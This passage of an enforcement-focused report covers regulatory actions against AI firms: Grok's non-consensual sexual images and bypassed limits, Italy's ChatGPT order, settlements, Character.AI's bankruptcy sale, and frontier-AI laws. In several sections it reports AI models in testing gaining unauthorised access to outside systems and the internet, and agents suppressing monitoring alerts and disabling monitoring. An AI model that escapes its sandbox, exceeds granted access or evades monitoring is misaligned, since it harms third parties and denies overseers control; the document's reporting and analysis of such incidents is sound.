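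Large companies also attract more scrutiny. Stanford researchers and national newspapers are unlikely to examine a small app developer's privacy promises, so a small company can break an order for years without anyone noticing. The famous cases could therefore make breaches look more common than they are, but there may also be many breaches that nobody has found.

GAO's review of CPSC recalls comes closer to an audit across many agreements. It measured whether firms filed their monthly reports, which many had missed, but a firm that filed nothing may still have repaired every product. A better audit would choose orders at random, inspect each company whether or not anyone had complained, and include orders from contested cases for comparison.

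## Enforcement against chatbots and image generators

The cases against AI chatbots and image generators are too recent to have produced a long record of kept or broken promises like Boeing's. But outsiders can check these products far more easily than a factory's paperwork, because anyone with an account can type a request and see the result. Journalists, researchers and campaigners repeatedly did this with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X.

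### How Grok changed

On 29 December 2025 xAI launched an image-editing feature for Grok, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Two days later, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, users began asking the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days. At that rate, each week of delay would have added about 1.4 million more.

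| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Flood of sexualised images begins |
| 5 January 2026 | British regulator Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | X begins to limit Grok's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
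| 16 January | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 26 January | European Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 26 March | Amsterdam court orders xAI and X to stop the images in the Netherlands |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation without making any findings |
| Early December | Ofcom's and the Commission's cases remain open |

The first restriction limited the feature to paying subscribers but did not remove the danger. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app. The restriction of 14 January also covered paying subscribers.

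X announced both restrictions before any finding or settlement. It announced the first before Ofcom, California or the Commission had opened a formal case over the images. California's letter, which was only a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit, arrived two days after X announced the second. It told xAI to stop creating and distributing the images immediately and gave it five days to confirm that it was acting. The letter might have encouraged xAI to keep its promise, but it can't explain why X made that promise.

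### Regulators or public outcry?

A senior Commission official said that probably none of X's changes would have happened without the Commission's intervention, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, relaying a Politico report. The Commission had judged X's first changes inadequate and raised its concerns with the company, which then did more. It had also sent X a request for information and an order to preserve documents, according to Newswav's *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. X had reason to take these steps seriously, because the Commission had fined it €120 million for other breaches a month earlier.

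The other explanation is public outcry. X announced the curbs after a wave of global outrage, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Irish Examiner. Foo and Tabahriti (2026) reported in *Musk’s X investigated by EU over Grok sexualised images after public outcry* that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines also temporarily blocked Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access once xAI said it had added safeguards.

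The dates cannot separate these causes, since the outrage, Ofcom's deadline, the Commission's questions and the national blocks all fell within a few weeks. X stopped Grok from publicly posting sexualised images in any country, but it blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing only in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name. Fear of the law explains that geographic limit more easily than the outrage does, because the outrage was worldwide.

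Legal pressure therefore probably shaped at least part of the response. The official's claim that nothing would have changed without Brussels goes beyond the evidence. The official knew what the Commission had told X in private, but also had an interest in making the Commission's work look effective. Ofcom could make a similar claim. Public anger and official pressure were also hard to separate because Ofcom had contacted X in response to the public reports.

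### Whether the restrictions held

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, five days after X announced the new limits. An "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). This alone does not show that the limits had failed, because xAI openly offered a "spicy mode" for adult content and X had promised only to protect real people. The more damaging result was that users could avoid the limits by going to Grok's own website or using Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. Grok refused when Euronews asked it for a sexual image the next day, but one refusal is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

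Reuters ran a better test, in which nine reporters gave Grok dozens of controlled prompts after X had announced the new limits, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). They told the chatbot that the people in the pictures were vulnerable or would be humiliated, and it still produced sexualised images of them. However, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images. A test like this can prove that a safeguard fails, but not how often ordinary users exploit the failure. On this evidence, the January changes reduced the public spread of the images much more than they reduced Grok's ability to make them.

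A Dutch court then had to decide whether xAI had done enough. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February to demand that they stop, and applied for interim relief on 19 February (Amsterdam District Court, 2026). It went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). xAI argued that its measures were effective, but the court rejected this after Offlimits produced a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing (Al Jazeera, *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*).

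On 26 March, 50 days after the letter from Offlimits, the court ordered the companies to stop generating and distributing such images of people in the Netherlands without their explicit permission, along with child sexual abuse material. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still exploit it in this way, and required the companies to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Jahangir describes the order as the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual content.

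Although the court's order was only an interim measure, obtained by a charity, it went further than anything Ofcom or the Commission had ordered. Its weakness was that the court capped the penalty of €100,000 a day at €10 million for each company. A company that ignored the order would reach the cap after 100 days and owe nothing more under this penalty for further delay.

### What the open investigations have achieved

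Ofcom's investigation has already led to a change at X without a violation finding. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), staff using formal powers to gather evidence discovered that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children and stated that it was making no findings on it, although it could return to the subject. As a result, the public does not know whether the flaw broke the law.

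Ofcom also obtained changes to a product it had little power over. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services on which users share content with one another. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created illegal images. But in January, after Ofcom approached it, the company behind Grok, since renamed SpaceXAI, had blocked the app from creating images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Ofcom, the company later stopped people with British internet addresses from generating or viewing pornographic images with the app, and stopped its "companion" chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them.

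A bargaining theory based only on the threat of a fine would not predict these concessions. SpaceXAI might have feared a wider law, since the government had promised to look at how to regulate chatbots, or it might have wanted to stay on good terms with a regulator while its sister service was under investigation. Changes made this way are less secure, because Ofcom would have trouble punishing the company for reversing those the Act does not cover. The Reuters test also raises doubts about how well the January restrictions worked.

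Ofcom has meanwhile negotiated with X over a different problem. In May 2026, X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours. It has to send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year. The Commission found that AliExpress's commitments lacked specific targets like these. X met the targets in its first report, but Ofcom still had concerns about whether X was taking illegal posts down. A company can review a report within a day and still wrongly leave the post up, and the public cared more about the result than the speed the targets measured. Ofcom plans to check the figures against its own tests.

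When the European Commission opened its case, it warned that X could face interim measures if it made no "meaningful adjustments" to its service, Foo and Tabahriti reported. X had already announced restrictions, which probably made such an order harder to justify, even though the Commission thought they did not resolve all the risks. A partial fix can therefore protect a company from a stronger temporary order while leaving some of the danger in place.

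More than ten months later, the Commission had not decided the case. A finding could settle whether X had to assess Grok's risks before releasing it, which a software change cannot do. The legal scholar Vergnolle points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If platforms can leave built-in chatbots out of these reports, other companies might do the same.

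Lawmakers acted before the Commission reached a decision. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Future cases can focus on what a system generates, which is easier to test than whether a platform assessed its risks properly.

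### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy had used an interim measure against a chatbot almost three years before the Grok scandal. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante was concerned about a recent data leak, the legal basis for training the chatbot on personal data, and the lack of any check on users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

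OpenAI and the Garante then negotiated the service's return. In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. By then it had expanded its privacy notice, created a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data for training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The age check was weak because a child could falsely confirm their age, and the Garante had asked for a proper age-verification system to follow later in the year.

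The formal case took far longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced that OpenAI had broken data protection law and fined it €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not reported the 2023 leak to the regulator. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

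The interim order changed the product within a month, while the finding took 21 months and was overturned by the first court to review it. The prospect of a formal case may still have led OpenAI to offer more in April 2023 than it otherwise would have. But other AI developers can no longer rely on the Garante's decision to learn whether they may train models on personal data.

The Garante could act quickly because, like California's DMV in the Cruise case, it had the power to stop the activity first and argue about the law afterwards. The remedy was also unusually simple, because OpenAI could block access in one country without rebuilding the product. But Italians who used ChatGPT for harmless purposes lost it for a month, and people elsewhere kept using the version that had worried the Garante.

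### Agreements over error rates and training data

Two agreements from September 2024 show what regulators can obtain from AI companies without proving a violation. The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given it patient data. Pieces advertised that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries had seriously false content, a measure it called the "severe hallucination rate". The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

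The case ended in an assurance of voluntary compliance, a form of settlement under Texas consumer law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to:

- explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor check it
- avoid misleading customers about the product's accuracy, testing and limits
- tell customers about harmful uses or misuses that it knows of or should know of
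- describe to customers the data and models behind the product

These duties last five years. If Pieces breaches them, the breach is initial evidence of a deceptive practice under Texas law. This makes the assurance stronger than a mere promise but weaker than a consent order with its own penalties.

The duty to explain the calculation is useful because a customer who learns how many summaries a company checked can quickly judge its claimed error rate. If experts check a random sample of summaries and find no severe errors, for example, they need about 300,000 of them to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. However, the agreement does not require Pieces to make the software more accurate. It also never established the real error rate, so a hospital that bought the product because of the old figure learned only that the state doubted that figure.

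The Irish agreement concerned X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which began in May 2024. In early August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X because the company has its European base in Dublin, urgently asked the Irish High Court to suspend the practice. Within days, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it agreed to follow those terms permanently, and the court struck out the case.

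As in the TikTok Lite case, X gave way when an interim measure looked likely. It made this promise in court proceedings, which gave it more force than a press release would have. But the undertaking did not settle whether the training had been lawful or what should happen to anything Grok had already learned from the posts. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts, so the quick agreement had postponed the legal question. The promise was about training data, so it also did not restrict what pictures Grok could make 16 months after X made it.

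Outsiders would struggle to check either agreement because they can't see which posts X uses in a training run or how often a hospital's software produces false information. Boeing's factory records present the same difficulty.

### Character.AI and a change of owner

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters or act as companions. Parents sued the company after teenagers harmed or killed themselves. One suit alleged that a chatbot had engaged in a relationship with a 14-year-old boy and encouraged his suicidal thoughts before he died (National Law Review, 2026). In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a central part of its product. Regulators were investigating the company, but by then none had made a finding against it or settled with it over those conversations.

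Character.AI settled five of the private cases in 2026, according to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). The company did not disclose the terms. The families may have received substantial compensation, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company promised them to keep the restrictions, or for how long.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and wanted to sell the business by the end of the year. On 14 October, 40 state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with unresolved safety and privacy problems. They warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors. A new owner can drop a company's voluntary policy, whereas a consent order usually binds successors, though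 a firm that buys assets out of bankruptcy might dispute that it is a successor. States can also sue for an order, as some have sued OpenAI.

The states' second concern was users' conversations with the chatbots. The purchase contract covers these conversations, account data and training datasets as well as the apps and AI models, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). In an objection filed on 20 November, a coalition of states pointed out that some users had revealed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The states also argued that the contract did not require the buyer to honour the existing privacy policies or users' deletion requests after the sale, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

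Character.AI replied that it would not transfer any accounts or data of users under 18. More than 2.1 million of its 21 million US accounts were registered with an age below 18. But the transfer could still include the accounts of children who had entered a false birth date, unless the company's own age estimates had identified them as minors. The company also argued that it was selling a working platform, not selling data to a broker, so that existing users could keep their characters and conversations.

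Bankruptcy makes such protections harder to secure because the seller is trying to raise money for its creditors, and conditions on the data could lower the price. The process is also fast. Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder, was formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, according to the states. It first offered $10 million, and by 2 December had raised its bid to $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other benefits. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a technology licence.

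As of 5 December 2026, neither sale was final. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month. On 3 December the attorneys general and the consumer privacy watchdog in the case asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The states want the judge at least to exclude the most sensitive data from the sale and make user protections a condition of it. If the judge agrees, the new owner will have to follow a court order on those points, whatever it does with Character.AI's own policies.

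## Legal powers over frontier AI developers and the first cases

Most of the chatbot cases relied on laws written for other problems, such as privacy, misleading advertising and illegal posts. The EU and several US states also have newer laws aimed at frontier AI developers. Officials had barely used these laws when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that, during internal testing, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. As of 5 December 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, and no official had announced a settlement over the incident.

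### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test these models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (dangers that could spread widely through society), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident.

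The Commission acts through its AI Office and has four main powers:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it requires a developer to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have given it serious and well-supported grounds for concern.
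4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

The measures in the third step are officially called "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, hear its reply, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU Court of Justice.

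The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model, so the Commission can punish obstruction without first proving that a model was dangerous. CPSC and the DMV had no comparable option in their cases against Amazon and Tesla, which concerned the product or the way the company sold it.

Article 93 also provides a negotiated route. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requiring any measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This works much like a commitment decision in competition law, but the rules are less detailed. Article 93 does not require the Commission to ask outsiders for comments, set an end date or specify when it can reopen the case.

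The lack of a comment stage could matter a great deal for AI, because outside researchers might notice that a promised safeguard is easy to bypass, or that nobody could check whether the developer had kept its promise. The Commission can still choose to consult them, and it has a panel of independent scientists to advise it.

The consequences of breaking a commitment are also less clear. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply with a measure it requested under Article 93, and must take commitments into account when setting a fine. The article does not separately list breaking a commitment as a ground for a fine. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is a kind of requested measure, but it has not yet had to test that argument.

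### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they will prevent catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) describes these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The act also prohibits developers from misleading the public about whether they are complying.

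The company writes the framework, so it largely decides what the state can later enforce. Officials can find violations more easily when the framework makes specific promises. Developers that expect strict enforcement therefore have a reason to promise less, although customers and researchers may criticise them for it.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The attorney general has to sue to impose it, so in a contested case a court makes the violation finding. Nobody else can sue for these penalties. SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 93, but the attorney general can settle a lawsuit in the ordinary way.

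An early dispute showed how much depends on the attorney general. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was complying because the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The Midas Project could publicise its reading of the framework but could not take it to court. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case, which leaves the dispute without a ruling.

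SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not during tests designed to provoke deception.

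The July incident fell outside this definition. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A report might not have informed the public anyway, because developers report only to the state office, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

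According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover risks a company anticipates, so they are a poor substitute for prompt reports of actual incidents.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to change as threats evolved. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but on 24 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Stricter rules would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI was not necessarily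 seeking tighter limits on itself alone.

### New York and the White House

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

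As in California, the attorney general has to sue. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, and barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without that ban, the state has less basis for stopping a release, and its cases are more likely to be about missing reports and false statements.

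The accord that major AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is the weakest of the new instruments. They agreed to develop AI responsibly, but the accord is nonbinding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so no official can enforce it directly. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face a lawsuit for deceiving customers, but the state would have to prove the deception from the beginning.

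### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The most important negotiated agreement, with OpenAI, predates most of these laws. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise so that investors could own ordinary shares in its business. The attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan, but both negotiated instead. On 28 October 2025, each announced that OpenAI had made enough promises for the plan to go ahead.

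The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. California Attorney General Bonta had investigated the recapitalization plan for about a year and a half when he announced that he had obtained concessions to protect the charity's assets and ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

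The main safety promises were:

- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require safeguards, or stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow the release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not investors' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.
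- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to how it is governed.

These are more intrusive than anything in SB 53. A state could hardly have ordered a company's directors to disregard investors' interests after an ordinary consumer case. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose a reorganisation on which large investments depended. The company had little to gain from dragging out the talks, unlike a manufacturer that keeps selling its product while a case continues.

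The two offices published the main terms, so the public can read what OpenAI promised. The public has more difficulty seeing whether the committee does its job, because the committee generally deliberates in private. Its best-known power, to stop a release, comes too late for a danger that arises during testing. The committee can require other safeguards, but outsiders do not know whether it tried to require any before July 2026.

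Neither agreement records a violation, and neither is a court order, so a breach would not be contempt of court. To enforce either one, an attorney general would have to sue over the agreement or use the office's general powers over charities. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes California's agreement as binding, but a binding agreement with no fixed penalty is weaker than a consent order that specifies one.

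A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, had asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. It wanted him to examine whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments and whether the foundation was independent enough, given the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Bonta sued OpenAI over its testing and its statements about safety, but did not separately claim that it had broken the 2025 agreement.

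| Instrument | Who decides whether there was a violation? | Main sanction | Negotiated route |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission; the EU Court of Justice can review its decision | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Binding commitments under Article 93 |
| California's SB 53 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | Ordinary settlement of a lawsuit |
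| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Ordinary settlement of a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements | A court, if an attorney general sues | No fixed penalty | Negotiated from the start |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | Voluntary from the start |

### Changes OpenAI made on its own

OpenAI announced changes well before any official sued over the July incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public*, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and more isolated places to test them.

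On 18 August, four weeks after its disclosure, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). On 16 September it published rules for disclosing similar incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

OpenAI began a second, broader pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

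No regulator or court had ordered these steps. They slowed OpenAI down in a competitive industry, so they were more than public relations. But the second pause followed another lapse, which suggests the first round of changes had not been enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and outsiders could not confirm that the new safeguards worked.

It is unclear from the dates why OpenAI acted. Over the same weeks, it faced official investigations, intense press coverage and protests from within the industry. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent a repeat, since its models could damage the company's systems.

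OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a report in late August. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The researchers could therefore explain much of what the models did but little about what OpenAI should have done, which an official would need to know to decide whether the company broke a rule.

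Reuters adds that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed similar incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

### Information requests from Brussels

The incident gave the EU's AI Office an early occasion to use its new powers. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. On 14 October she announced that the office had started to enforce the rules and had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

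Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech, but Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. The request to Anthropic followed the company's disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

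Information requests have an advantage over voluntary exchanges because a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. A request does not accuse the company of a violation or find that one occurred. The AI Office issued formal requests about ten weeks after its new powers took effect, which is quick by the standards of EU competition cases. By early December it had not announced an evaluation of either company's models, a preliminary finding or an offer of commitments.

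The Commission may struggle to go further because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the incidents. If they are right, the EU could not punish unsafe testing before a model's release, though it could withdraw a dangerous model afterwards.

The Commission could respond in at least two ways. One of the OpenAI models in the July incident was already on the market, so the exemption may not protect all of the testing. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches other organisations' systems. OpenAI could reply that it intended to run an isolated internal test. Until the Commission or a court decides, developers do not know how much of their testing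 the Act covers.

A commitment decision could leave that question open. If OpenAI offered better isolation and outside checks, the Commission might get them sooner than it could establish that the Act applies. But other developers could still argue that their testing is exempt.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta had announced a formal investigation into the incident by early September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

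Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, about seven weeks after the subpoena and 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Reuters describes it as the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents.

The first of his two claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI did not follow its own policies, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the incident.

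The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. States have more often used nuisance law against dangers such as pollution, so a ruling would help show whether it also applies to AI development.

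The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes no claim under SB 53. Its heading cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws. SB 53 could still support the case, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But the state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, not the $1 million available under SB 53.

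The limits of SB 53 help explain this choice. The July incident did not trigger the law's duty to report, and the law provides for penalties but does not expressly let the attorney general ask a court to change how a developer works, whereas the older laws do. Bonta wants an order that would make OpenAI test its models safely, and he also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

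The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million customers who had received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The order to change its testing could matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, unless the court counted violations by customer or in a similar way.

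The figure of 80 comes from the company's reports to the attorney general and does not mean that OpenAI's models carried out 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR notes that it is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The investigation made the figure public within weeks, long before any finding, because Bonta included it in a public complaint. If he had settled before filing, he might have kept the number confidential in return for better terms.

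OpenAI disputes how the state has presented the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaviour, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also promised to keep working with the attorney general.

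The state describes that cooperation very differently, alleging that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court could test this allegation quite easily by comparing what the state requested with what OpenAI sent. It will be harder to decide whether the testing was unreasonable by the standards of an industry where other developers had similar incidents.

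Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The complaint cites the company's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that candour helps the people who sue them, but the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding too much, so silence carries a legal risk. Developers would have a clearer incentive to disclose if the law required prompt reports or gave some credit for them.

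Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, filed a broader case in the same court in November 2026, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The groups want a court order but no penalties, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the judge could dismiss the groups' case without deciding whether the companies' testing was unsafe.

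### Florida's request and the eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI before the July incident. Its ten-count complaint of 1 June 2026 also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on judge-made common law. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding serious risks, including to children, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

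On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction that would apply until the trial. He wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and warn users about the product's risks each time they log in, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.

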